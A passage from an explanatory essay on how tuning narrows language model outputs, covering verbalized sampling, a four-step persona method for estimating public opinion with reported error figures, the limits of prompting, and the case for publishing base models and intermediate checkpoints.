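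Another option is to ask for several answers at once, with a probability for each. *Verbalized Sampling*, the paper that measured typicality bias, suggests asking, for example, for five jokes with their probabilities. Even a model that favors typical responses should then give varied jokes, because a typical response to such a request is a varied list. The paper reports that these prompts made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. This fits the finding that tuned models often describe the spread of public opinion better than they reproduce it. But the model generates the probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would actually give each answer.

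Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, take a more elaborate approach to estimating public opinion. Given a survey question and a country, their system works in four steps:

1. A language model chooses which of education, religion and ethnicity matter for the question. The system always includes age and gender.
2. The system combines these attributes into groups, using public population statistics, and a language model removes implausible combinations.
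3. A language model invents a typical member of each group and writes several different perspectives that such a person might hold.
4. For each perspective, a language model gives probabilities for the survey's answer options, and the system averages them.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 28,763 combinations of question and country. They measured error with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the error was 0.391 when the model was asked directly, 0.355 with an earlier method that combines models trained on text from different communities, and 0.268 with the new method. Across four models and two sets of questions, the new method's error was 8% to 26% lower than the earlier method's.

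Much of the improvement came from writing several perspectives per group. On questions with data on individual respondents, using only one perspective raised the error from 0.211 to 0.314. This suggests that treating all members of even a narrow group as alike is a serious mistake.

On a smaller set of health and environment questions, the method took about three times as long as the earlier one. It multiplies population shares as if they were independent. If 10% of a country belongs to a religious minority and 30% has a degree, it counts 3% of the population as graduates from that minority, whatever the true figure. Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting by population, partly because the model made larger errors on larger groups. Equal weighting favors small groups, but this result is not evidence that the system represents them well.

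### Why prompting has a limit

A prompt changes which knowledge a model uses but adds none to its weights. If a tuned model gives an obscure fact once in a million answers, a prompt that makes the fact ten times as likely raises that only to once in 100,000. A user would almost never see the fact, and could not easily recognise it among the wrong answers.

Invented personas have the same limit. If a model can no longer produce the arguments of a small religious group, prompting it to speak as a member may yield mainstream arguments in religious language. Wu and colleagues warn that their system may reproduce stereotypes and that its plausibility check could remove real minority groups. A language model's judgment of which people are plausible is a poor safeguard for people about whom it has little information.

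When prompting fails to recover a fact, training may still help, since reinforcement learning has recovered facts that extensive sampling had failed to produce. Knowledge that has been deleted from the model has to come from an outside source, such as a search tool, which can supply a fact only if someone has written it down where the tool can find it.

### What publishing base models would allow

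If a company publishes its base model, researchers could check whether it can produce facts that the assistant no longer gives, and writers could sample it for variety. Outside developers could also build their own assistants from it, using different raters or a RAD anchor made from their own community's texts. Without the base model, they can protect only what is still accessible after the company's tuning.

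Releasing intermediate versions of a model is also useful, because with only the base model and the final release, researchers can measure the total change but can't tell which training stage caused it. The developers of OLMo and similar models released a version from each stage, which allowed Kou and colleagues to trace the decline in British spelling to particular stages. Kou and colleagues recommend that developers report what each training update favours, as well as how the finished model replies.

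Publishing a base model has drawbacks. The model has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a company may not want to give competitors its most expensive product.

The leading laboratories could do much of this work without publishing any weights. They could use their own base models as anchors during training. They could also ask the base and tuned versions the same questions about rare facts, dialects and minority views, and publish the differences with each release. Giving outside researchers supervised access to the base model would let them check those results and add questions the laboratories had not thought to ask.
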